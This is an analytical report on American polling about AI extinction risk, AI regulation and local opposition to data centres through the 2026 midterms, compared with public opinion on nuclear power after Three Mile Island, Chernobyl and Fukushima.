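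Among the ideological groups YouGov describes, liberals account for most of the change since 2023 in concern about AI ending humanity. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published around September 2026. Responses to Pew's question diverged in a similar way, except that conservative Republicans became less concerned.

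### How wording sets the level

Between a sixth and three-quarters of Americans appear to fear that AI could wipe out humanity, depending on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found at the end of September 2026 that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 28 points above YouGov's figure from the spring. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll in which only 27% of registered voters called extinction because of AI likely.

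Much of the gap between Quinnipiac and YouGov probably comes from the verbs in their questions. YouGov asked about the possibility that AI "will cause the end" of the human race, and Quinnipiac asked whether it could potentially threaten survival. Someone might worry about a threat to survival and still expect people to survive.

Part of the gap comes from people who don't choose a side. YouGov found that 18% were not sure, while Quinnipiac's answers left only 2% unaccounted for. Among YouGov respondents who gave an opinion, 54% were concerned (45 out of every 83). Excluding people without an opinion from both polls narrows the gap from 28 points to about 20.

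The remaining gap might reflect a real rise in concern over the summer, since the Quinnipiac poll followed highly publicized warnings about rogue AI agents. But a softly worded question had found a similar level of concern three years earlier. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports that in an August 2023 YouGov poll of registered voters, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed that AI "could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Comparing Quinnipiac's 73% with YouGov's 46% from April 2023 would therefore suggest a surge, but comparing it with the August 2023 figures would not.

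People who give the same answer about whether AI threatens human survival can have different dangers in mind, such as a terrorist using a chatbot or machines revolting against humans. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov poll for CBS News also from September, found that most Americans worried that AI would harm people on its own, and even more worried about people using it to harm others.

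This may help to explain results that look contradictory. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reports that 61% of respondents in an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. People who believe this and also expect AI to destroy humanity might be thinking of misuse, which doesn't require a superhuman machine, or they might be agreeing with whatever the pollster suggested.

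### Fearing an outcome and thinking it likely

In April 2023, YouGov deliberately changed the context of its question about extinction, after critics complained that the original poll had primed people to be afraid. In that poll, YouGov had first asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and whether people supported a pause in AI development, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". For the new survey of 1,000 adults, YouGov left out the question on intelligence and moved the one on the pause to after the question on extinction. It also listed AI among nine possible causes of human extinction, and let people say that it was impossible for AI to end the human race, which 10% did. Again, 46% were concerned. So priming probably had little effect on the original poll, or its effect happened to match that of the new questions.

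The new survey also measured concern separately from perceived likelihood. In it, 44% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, close to the 46% who were concerned about it. By contrast, 62% thought an "act of God" was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about that. Perhaps people who expect God to end the world don't think worrying would help, or don't think the end of the world would be bad.

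"How concerned are you about the possibility" is ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose Carol puts the chance that AI kills everyone at one in a thousand, but says she is very concerned because the outcome would be so terrible. Her uncle puts the chance at one in three, but he is 88 and says he is not very concerned. Both have understood the question, and the poll would record Carol as more concerned even though her uncle thinks extinction is over 300 times as likely.

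People's answers to these questions are also inconsistent. Early in the same survey, before any cause came up, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race. Yet 66% were then concerned about nuclear weapons ending it and 46% about AI doing so, though extinction from any cause must be at least as likely as extinction from a particular one. YouGov calls this the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. A more charitable reading is that people become more concerned about a danger when naming a cause makes it easier to imagine. Similarly, in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, only 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, fewer than were concerned about AI doing so in spring 2026, though AI is a technology.

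To get a rough probability from respondents, it is better to ask directly how likely an outcome is by a set date. Rethink Priorities (2023) did this in April when it polled 2,444 American adults, asking about worry over AI separately from the risk of extinction within 10 and 50 years.

The ambiguity of "concerned" is a steady error, so it distorts comparisons over time less than estimates of how many people are concerned. Comparisons between groups or dangers within a single survey are also fairly reliable, though old and young people may read the word differently. The least reliable figure is the share of the public that "fears" extinction, which is the one headlines usually report.

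### An hour at Harvard

Kestin and Soares studied a small group of people over a single evening. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gave a public talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics educator, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

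The audience answered the same anonymous questions on their phones before and after the event. The main question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely without outside interference. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range to calculate averages. About 180 people attended, 129 answered beforehand, 113 answered afterwards, and 89 could be matched across both surveys. Unlike most AI polling, the matched responses track the same people over time, though only for about an hour.

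The average estimate rose about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) stayed in the same range, while 29 people moved up and 6 moved down. The median went from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. The average gives a better idea of the size of the shift, because with ranges this wide the median can only stay the same or jump to another range, and here only a few people had to cross a boundary for it to jump.

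Newcomers moved most. Kestin and Soares divided people by how much they said they had previously heard or read about the arguments:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

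The four groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers' larger shift wasn't just a result of having more room to move. The fall among the experts comes from two people, and Kestin and Soares treat it as tentative. People's confidence in their estimates also rose, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale overall and by 0.8 among those who had heard only a little. Nobody tested whether people understood the arguments any better.

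Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as worded in the May 2023 statement on extinction, rose from 93% to 96%. By comparison, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement in a July 2023 poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The audience was evidently unusual, having chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. More than four-fifths of the matched participants had already heard at least a moderate amount about the arguments, so only 16 people represent the uninformed majority of the public.

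The study had no control group. Only about an hour passed, so outside events can't explain the shift, as they might in the Swiss surveys. But people who have just heard a speaker may feel they should agree with him, even on an anonymous form, and some would probably have changed their answers after thinking about the subject for an hour without Soares. To separate these effects, researchers would have needed a comparison group of similar people who heard a talk on another subject, or a debate with an equally forceful opponent.

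Two other features of the study could exaggerate the results. Attendees rated their prior familiarity only after the event, so those who found the talk eye-opening may have rated their earlier knowledge lower than they would have beforehand. That would strengthen the link between being new to the subject and changing one's mind. In addition, 40 people answered only the first survey, and if sceptics were more likely to leave early, their absence would inflate the average shift. Soares was also both the speaker and one of the two researchers, and the other researcher, Kestin, was the moderator.

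Even so, a rise of 10 to 12 points among people with little or moderate familiarity is a plausible estimate of the effect of an hour of argument on an interested listener. Most of the public will only see a headline or hear a sentence in a conversation, which probably has less effect.

### One sentence of warning

In April 2023, YouGov tested how information like that in a headline affects support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Each respondent was randomly shown one of three versions of the question. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, and 61% when it mentioned that over 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". Support was 60% when the question also mentioned critics' view that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with enormous benefits.

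Because chance decided who saw which version, no difference in the readers' interest or prior beliefs can explain the results, apart from bad luck. This is the great advantage over the Harvard study. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, but the test was too small to support much more than that. With about 333 people per version, the standard error of the difference between 57% and 61% is:

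√(0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 333 + 0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 333) = 0.038, or 3.8 points

The margin of error is about 7.5 points, and somewhat more after weighting. The warning could have raised support by as much as 11 points or lowered it by as much as 3. The test measured support for a policy, so it can't show whether the warning made anyone think catastrophe more likely.

Neither experiment can show how long an effect lasts, because nobody questioned the participants again weeks or months later. In YouGov's polling, support for the version that cited the letter fell from 69% in the large poll of April 3, shortly after the letter appeared, to 61% about a week later. This may indicate how quickly support fades, but the later survey had a much smaller sample and different questions before it, which could explain the whole drop.

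The American extinction series covers a longer period. Concern fell from 46% soon after the letter to 36% by the end of 2024. If the letter and the other warnings that spring had raised concern, most of the effect may have worn off within 20 months. But YouGov's series starts only after the letter appeared, so there is no earlier figure for measuring how much concern the letter added.

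## Salience and demand for oversight

Within months of ChatGPT's release, most Americans wanted rules on AI, but few ranked AI among the country's priorities until the second half of 2026. In the midterm elections that November, hardly anyone called it the main reason for their vote.

Respondents can agree with a survey statement without giving anything up, but naming AI as a priority means leaving another issue off the list, and choosing a candidate because of AI may mean rejecting the one they prefer on every other issue.

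### Agreement

Less than five months after ChatGPT's release, YouGov polls found majority support for a six-month pause in AI development. A pause is a drastic measure, so support for milder rules was probably higher.

Later polls ask different questions, which makes growth since 2023 hard to measure, but they show similar majorities. In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator, a polling project that advises progressive campaigners, had found 60% in December 2025, so support rose at a rate of about 7 points a year. If each sample had about 1,000 people, the margin of error on the change is around 4 points, so the rise is probably real but may have been small.

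Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more regulation. So did 62% of frequent AI users and even 57% of people who said they love the technology.

People agree less about who should regulate AI than about the need for regulation. Navigator Research asked respondents to pick the three bodies they would most trust with the job. Independent experts came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each, and 17% trusted nobody on the list.

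Another October poll, by the Associated Press and NORC, asked about the pace of AI development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% said it was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. But respondents could rate every goal as very important, and about half also called promoting technological innovation extremely or very important, which might conflict with the other two goals.

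The gap between the parties depends on the question. It was 13 points on Navigator's question about regulation, but about 25 on AP-NORC's question about pace, where three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". One possible reason is that President Trump has publicly opposed slowing AI down, because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Republicans may hear more criticism of him in "too fast" than in "more regulation".

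About four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI, and only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats think their own party would handle it better. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. People who want stricter rules therefore have no obvious party to vote for, which makes it harder to turn public agreement into votes.

### Priority

The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In that poll, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, but Jain reports that only 6% put AI among their two top issues. 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as an important issue.

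These figures imply that expecting extinction hardly affected people's priorities. Of every 100 voters, 27 thought extinction likely, and 25 of those left AI out of their top two issues, so about 2 (7%) included it. About 4 of the other 73 voters (5%) included it. The published figures are rounded, so the real shares could be equal.

Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters who don't see its effects in their own lives. He notes that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two where AI is already most present. He compares the issue to abortion, where polls didn't show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. Jain's explanation is plausible, but there are others. Some voters may expect extinction only in the distant future, and some may think no politician could prevent it.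 Others may have agreed with a frightening statement without thinking much about it.

Priority has since risen quickly. Navigator Research asks Americans which five issues the president and Congress should focus on, and the share who include AI grew as follows:

| Date | AI among top five issues |
| --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
| October 2026 | 21% |

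The share rose by half a point a month until August and by about 5 points a month afterwards. By comparison, concern about AI rose by 1.8 points a month during the 2023 jump. In October, AI reached the level of crime and taxes but remained far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%). Each of the last two increases is larger than the margin of error, which would be 3 to 3.5 points for samples of about 1,000.

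The surge could come from warnings or from the election campaign. Heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown at the time, and candidates were arguing about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI systems run on. Clark (2026) reports in *After Playing the Villain in the Midterms, Data Center Operators Regroup* that the head of a data-centre services company estimated that political advertising about data centres totalled roughly $172 million, nearly all of it hostile. If the campaign explains most of the rise, the share should fall now that the election is over.

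Answers to open-ended questions show almost no sign that Americans see AI as a priority. Gallup (2026) asked Americans every month from January to July to name the country's most important problem, and had no separate category for AI. The nearest category, "advancement of computers/technology", got 1% in April and less than 0.5% in every other month. Some people who had AI in mind may have said "jobs", but the unemployment category never got more than 3%.

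Responses to Gallup's question can change quickly when a new issue emerges. Mentions of war in the Middle East rose from less than 0.5% in February to 8% in April, then fell to 3% by July. Mentions of immigration doubled to 20% between January and February and were back at 11% by April. So the question was sensitive enough to detect a sudden national preoccupation with AI, and there wasn't one by July. But Gallup's series stops before most of the rise that Navigator found, so it can't confirm that rise.

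### What voters said in November

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November 3, 2026 election. Polls around the election gave very different estimates of how much AI mattered to voters.

AI appeared important to voters in NBC News' exit poll. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026), 23% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for the House of Representatives, and another 33% called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also describes data centres as a major factor for over half of voters.

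The NBC and CBS results may not be independent. In 2025, the five national television news networks and the Associated Press all relied on a single voter poll by the research firm SSRS (2025). If they did so again in 2026, both results came from the same interviews.

Other polls suggest that AI hardly affected how people voted. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the head of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, who said that after the election AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which less than 1% of the electorate considered AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress.

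These results are compatible, because the pollsters gave people different choices:

| Poll | What respondents did | Share for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NBC exit poll, November | Rated AI and data centres as a factor in their vote | 56% crucial or major, 23% crucial |
| Navigator Research, October | Chose five priorities | 21% |
| The Argument, May–June | Chose two top issues | 6% |
| Cygnal, after the election | Said what drove their vote | 1% |
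| New York Times/Siena, October | Said which issue was most important | under 1% |
| Gallup, July | Named the country's top problem in their own words | under 0.5% for all technology |

The dates and samples differ too, but the share choosing AI shrinks as people have to pass over more issues to choose it. In a rating question like NBC's, they don't have to pass over any, because a voter could call all five issues crucial. AI came last of the five, behind issues including government corruption (90% crucial or major) and the cost of living (89%).

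A question that allows only one answer misses every reason but the strongest. CNN's exit poll asked voters for their top issue, and Blaze Media's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) gives early results of 39% for the economy, 32% for democracy, 14% for immigration, 8% for healthcare, 4% for foreign policy and 3% for crime. These add up to 100%, so either AI wasn't on the list or almost nobody chose it.

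Carol's brother Dan, also hypothetical, lives in Trenton, Ohio, where companies want to build data centres. He is angry about his electricity bill and thinks the data centres will raise it. When NBC asks about AI and data centres, he calls them a major factor in his vote. When Cygnal asks what drove his vote, he says the economy. He also votes to ban large data centres from his town. His answers and his vote are consistent, and none of them reflects concern about AI escaping human control, which he has never thought about.

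So 23% is probably far too high an estimate of the share of people who voted on AI, and 1% is too low an estimate of the share it influenced. State results also suggest that the rating question measures general mood more than attention to a campaign. In Ohio, where AI and data centres were central to the Senate race, 55% of voters called them crucial or major, compared with 56% nationally and 53% in Mississippi, according to the Cato Institute.

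It is even harder to tell whether AI changed who won. Voters who rated the issue as important leaned towards Democrats, and candidates who promised to pause or limit data centres won in Texas, Ohio, Georgia and Arizona. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, so many of these candidates might have won anyway.

A Republican primary in Utah is better evidence, because party loyalty can't explain the result. In June, state senate president Stuart Adams lost 43% to 34% after championing an AI campus of up to 9 gigawatts, which residents feared would drain scarce water. According to Broadband Breakfast, he had won earlier races easily, and two county commissioners who backed the project also lost. A few voters who care strongly about an issue can decide a primary like this one, even if the issue barely registers in national polls.

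### Forty-one local votes

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and opponents of development won 40. According to Mills, voters passed 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counts 45 measures because it relies on a different tracking website, but it also lists Harwood as the opponents' only defeat.

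Across all the ballot measures, 77% of voters rejected data centres, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). In Ohio, which had about half of the measures, WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports 79% support for a ban on large facilities in Sunbury and 87% for restrictions in Perry. Trenton's ban on data centres above 25 megawatts passed with 80%.

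Voters have more reason to think about a ballot measure than a poll question because the result has legal force. But a ballot measure doesn't measure salience, because people vote on it separately from the races for Congress. A voter can support a measure on data centres without giving up anything she wants on prices or healthcare. Even Carol, who doesn't trust Congress to write a law on AI, could vote for a ban in her own town.

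The towns also aren't representative of the country. Residents were most likely to organise where a company had announced a project, and over half of the measures began as citizen initiatives. The 77% therefore shows what people in those places want. The work of getting the measures onto the ballot shows that data centres now have an issue public, whose members knocked on doors and drafted legal language. Very few people have done that over the risk of losing control of AI.

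In March 2026, Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, with 48% of all respondents strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% opposed in a survey that ended the same month. Gallup did not offer a neutral answer, which may account for part of the gap.

A survey for Salute, a company that sells services to data centres, found the reverse in September, with 41% in support and 27% opposed. Clark reports that a quarter were undecided and that support rose to 48% when the question mentioned competition with China. So the level of opposition depends heavily on how the question is worded and perhaps on who pays for the survey.

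The direction of change is clearer. Opposition in Annenberg's survey rose 3 points a month to reach 61% by July, and Gizmodo's *Report on Candidates for Office Finds AI Is More Talked-About Than Racism* mentions a Heatmap Pro survey in which opinion swung by 49 points in nine months. If that figure is the change in support minus opposition, about 25 in every 100 people switching sides would produce it.

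### Is opposition to data centres a demand for AI oversight?

Mostly not, if oversight means rules to prevent the harms AI systems could cause. In August 2026, a team of survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults whether they opposed data centres in their community, and 65% did. The researchers then asked for the reasons in people's own words. Their account in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) gives these shares:

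- environmental damage, 28%
- quality of life, including noise, 15%
- broad distrust of AI and the industry, 13%
- utility costs, 10%

If these are shares of the opponents, about 8% of all adults brought up distrust of AI. Open-ended answers probably understate distrust of AI, since someone who mentions water may also distrust it. But the local measures are also mainly about power demand, the size of buildings and the public's say in approving them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

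Others think a wider unease lies behind the votes. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told a Newsweek webinar that anxieties about AI influenced how people saw data centres. At the same event, Cygnal's chief executive said that people in his focus groups had called data centres "soulless", and that some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. CBS News found that voters' views of data centres were connected to their views of AI. A former official at the Federal Communications Commission suggested that people resent the concentration of power in a few hands, and that data centres make it visible.

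These accounts are plausible, but the Annenberg survey is evidence that opposition to local data centres and demand for AI regulation are largely separate. While the opposition rose, the share of respondents who said the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. If fear of AI had driven the opposition, demand for regulation would probably have grown too.

Party splits also differ between the two. In the August survey, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed data centres, but Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas among those that passed restrictions. Candidates' messages were more divided by party. According to Gizmodo, the Washington Post found that candidates' websites mentioned AI or data centres in 40% of races. Democrats seem to have accounted for 84% of the attention to data centres and 90% of the attention to broad harms from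 AI, and Republicans for 76% of the attention to China and national security.

Whatever their motives, these voters could slow AI down. Texas, Georgia and Ohio account for over 40% of planned American data-centre capacity. Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom* reports that by the morning after the election, senior leaders at OpenAI were discussing whether to lower their expectations for 2027 computing capacity. A delay might give regulators and the public more time to understand AI.

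But the effect is easy to exaggerate. Projects that already have permits in Ohio will largely go ahead, according to WVXU, and companies can build elsewhere, as Google is doing in Malaysia. The 25-megawatt cap in Trenton doesn't require anyone to test an AI model before releasing it. Counting the 40 victories as votes for AI safety would overestimate how many people would support an AI safety law that didn't affect their bills.

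### Two theories of public demand

Two older theories predict how demand for policy rises and falls. Anthony Downs, an American economist, described the "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first, a problem may alarm experts, but the public pays little attention. Then a dramatic event alarms the public and makes people enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. Interest declines as people gradually realise what a solution would cost. Finally, the issue enters a long period in which it gets less attention than at its peak but usually more than before the cycle began.

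The theory is about attention, so salience is the right test. AI fits the first stage well from 2023 until mid-2026. Experts had warned of extinction and most people, when asked, said they were worried, but few ranked AI as a priority. The rise in Navigator's figures from August 2026 looks like the alarm of the second stage.

Americans lack the enthusiasm about a quick solution that Downs described. Four in ten trust neither party on AI, and in AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), only 11% were confident in the government's ability to address the public's priorities in general. People who never expected a quick solution have less reason to be disappointed, so attention might fade more slowly than Downs predicted, or it might never have much effect on policy.

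Downs thought that the cycle applied to problems that hurt a minority of people, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and aren't exciting enough to hold attention for long. AI has the second feature. It may lack the third, since repeated incidents with rogue agents would keep it in the news. Job losses from AI have the first feature, because they hurt a minority so far, but higher electricity bills from data centres affect nearly everyone in a state such as Ohio. Attention to data centres may therefore last longer than attention to AI's other harms.

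Christopher Wlezien, a political scientist, compared the public to a thermostat in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). When a pollster asks whether people want more or less of a policy, their answer depends on the gap between what they want and what they have:

R = P* − P

Here P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the level the government supplies, and R is the demand for more. Suppose people want AI rules of strictness 6 on a ten-point scale and the present rules are at 2. R is then 4, and most people tell pollsters they want more regulation. If Congress raises the rules to 5, R falls to 1 and fewer people ask for more, although nobody has changed their mind about what the rules should be. Wlezien found this pattern in American defense and social spending, where support for further increases fell when the government spent more.

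The model applies to questions like Navigator's, which asks about more or less regulation. The federal government supplied little regulation between December 2025 and October 2026. According to the Cato Institute, the White House favored a light touch and self-regulation. State legislators introduced over 1,000 AI bills in two sessions, but these were only proposals. The model therefore predicts that demand for regulation would stay high or grow, and it grew from 60% to 66%. This is a weak test, because almost any theory would predict the same when the government does so little.

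The data also can't show which term in the equation changed. Americans may have come to want stricter rules after a year of alarming incidents, or they may have wanted the same rules all along and become more aware that those rules weren't in place.

The supply of policy had changed once before, with the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 and Trump revoked in January 2025. Concern about extinction in YouGov's series dipped and recovered at about the same times, as the thermostatic model roughly predicts. But the series measures concern, not demand for rules, and most of the fall could equally be Downs's decline in interest. The public also couldn't have responded to the order without noticing it, and few people could have named it.

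The theories can both be right, because Downs's is about priority and Wlezien's is about agreement. If Navigator's 21% falls during 2027 while 66% still want more regulation, that would fit Downs. A fall in the 66% soon after a major law would fit Wlezien, but such a law may not pass with a Democratic Congress and a Republican president. Ohio could provide an earlier test. If Wlezien is right, demand for further limits on data centres should drop in towns such as Trenton, which now have a ban, and stay steady in similar towns that don't.

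## Nuclear power: opinion before and after accidents

Pollsters have asked Americans about nuclear power for decades, a period that includes three major reactor accidents. Because the dates of the accidents are known, the polls can show how far a sudden event moves opinion and how much of the shift lasts.

### Early support and the slide of the 1970s

When companies began to sell nuclear electricity in the late 1950s, the public already saw both benefits and dangers in atomic energy, according to *The two faces of nuclear energy*, an industry council's review of polls from the 1940s onwards. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports that support started high and then fell. Opposition appeared in the 1960s, when environmentalists objected to the heat that plants released into streams, and weapons tests later made people ask about radioactive waste from reactors. Even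 so, support stayed well above 50% until 1979.

More precise comparisons begin in the 1970s. In a 1976 Cambridge Reports poll, 48% favored building more plants and 31% opposed it, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. Harris polls found larger margins. Supporters had once outnumbered opponents by three to one, but by October 1978 the ratio had fallen to two to one, according to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*.

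Opinion turned against local plants sooner, before any American reactor had had a famous accident. In June 1976, Gallup found that 45% of Americans were against a plant in their area and 42% were not. In October 1978, Harris found 56% opposed to one in their community and 35% in favor, a sharp reversal of its earlier results.

The American nuclear industry was also in trouble before the Three Mile Island accident, which people usually blame for reactor cancellations. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, point out that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

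### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but residents left the area and the accident drew enormous news coverage. Resources reviewed more than 40 polls from the following nine months. The most useful is the Harris series, in which Harris asked the same question before and after the accident: "In general, do you favor or oppose the building of more nuclear power plants?" The Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, supplied the data.

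| Date | Supporters' lead over opponents |
| --- | --- |
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October–November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

The lead shrank by 25 points within weeks, and 11 of those points (44%) had come back by January 1980. The second dip came when a presidential commission published its report on the accident, so news about the accident could move opinion again months later.

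The lead of one side over the other exaggerates changes in opinion, because it shifts by two points when one person in a hundred switches sides. Over the whole period, opposition to new plants grew by only 7 points.

Gallup also found a rise that partly faded. Support for cutting back nuclear operations until stricter rules were in place rose from 40% in 1976 to 66% just after the accident, then fell to 55% in 1980. About a year after the accident, 11 points of the 26-point increase (42%) had disappeared. If some of the increase came before the accident, the accident's effect was smaller and a larger share of it had faded.

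Beliefs about safety hardly changed. Between October 1978 and the week after the accident, the share of people who called nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by 2 points to 30%. Resources suggests that the accident confirmed what people already thought. Supporters could say that the emergency systems had worked, while opponents could say that only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

Most of the rise in opposition to local nuclear plants between 1976 and 1979 probably came before the Three Mile Island accident. Gallup found 60% against a plant in their area in April 1979, up 15 points since 1976, and attributes the increase to the accident. But Harris had found 56% opposed six months before the accident, and a CBS News–New York Times poll that repeated the Harris question just after the accident found almost no change.

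People are also unreliable at reporting their own changes of mind. After the accident, 42% told Cambridge Reports that it had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, but the Harris figures imply that only about 12% had switched sides even at the peak. Many of the 42% must have already been opposed, or have shifted too little to change their answer.

Nearly everyone had heard of the accident, but in a poll of the Rocky Mountain states a week later, only 23% felt well informed about it and 21% called themselves basically uninformed.

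The pollster Ann Bisconti, whose series on nuclear power goes back to 1983, argues that support for new plants took three years to fall after Three Mile Island. In *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (2021), she writes that the 1979 energy crisis made plants seem necessary until energy dropped off the public agenda around 1982. The Harris figures contradict her on the first weeks, but both accounts would fit if support fell immediately, partly recovered and then declined more slowly.

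### Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on April 26, 1986 was far worse, but its effect on American opinion is harder to measure because fewer polls were taken just before it. Two months later, Gallup found that 73% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their area. The previous reading, 60%, was seven years old, so the accident might account for all of the 13-point increase or very little of it.

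The sociologist Eugene Rosa, who reviewed three decades of polling with Riley Dunlap in 1994, thinks Chernobyl mattered a great deal. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, a summary written around 2001, he describes majority support before Three Mile Island, ambivalence after it, and strong opposition after Chernobyl that had barely changed since. In March 1999, 60% opposed building more plants and 26% favored it.

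Bisconti found almost the opposite. In her polls, support dipped slightly after Chernobyl and was higher by the autumn, while confidence in the safety of American plants rose. She was hardly a neutral observer, since she was testing safety messages for the industry's council at the time. Within a week of the accident, the industry was running an advertisement explaining that American reactors, unlike Chernobyl's, sit inside containment structures that keep radiation in. In May 1986, 66% of Americans recalled hearing about differences between Soviet and American plants, compared with 43% five years later.

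The two accounts rely partly on different questions. Rosa used questions about building more plants, while Bisconti used questions about favoring nuclear energy in general, and someone can accept the existing reactors but want no new ones. Wording also matters. In 1998, 47% of Bisconti's respondents agreed that "we should definitely build more nuclear power plants in the future", 21 points more than favored building more in the 1999 poll. The word "future" may explain much of that gap, since Rosa found that Americans had long expected nuclear power to be important one day without wanting it now.

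Opposition to local plants faded very slowly. Gallup used a new wording from 2001, so the table's first three figures are only roughly comparable with the last three:

| Date | Against a nuclear plant in their area |
| --- | --- |
| June 1976 | 45% |
| April 1979 | 60% |
| June 1986 | 73% |
| March 2001 | 63% |
| March 2007 | 59% |
| March 2026 | 53% |

Local opposition peaked after Chernobyl, then fell by about half a point a year for 40 years. It is still above its 1976 level.

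### Fukushima and the American recovery

The third accident began on March 11, 2011, when a tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Support for nuclear energy in the United States had peaked at 62% in Gallup's 2010 survey. It fell to 51% by 2015 and 44% in 2016, when a majority opposed nuclear energy for the first time since Gallup began asking in 1994 (Common Dreams, 2016).

An accident is a poor explanation for the last part of this decline. Support fell 7 points in one year, five years after Fukushima, and support among Republicans, who have traditionally been more in favor, fell from 68% to 53%. Gallup thought this was probably because oil and gas were cheap and plentiful, which made a risky alternative seem unnecessary. Bisconti's respondents also rated nuclear plants about as safe as before until 2014.

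Support then recovered to 55% in 2023 and 61% in 2025, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S*. The share who favor building more plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025, or 3.2 points a year, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025). Republicans gained 16 points and Democrats 15. The parties diverged a little on whether the federal government should encourage nuclear power. Between 2022 and 2026, the share who want it to do so rose by 12 points among Republicans and 6 among Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026).

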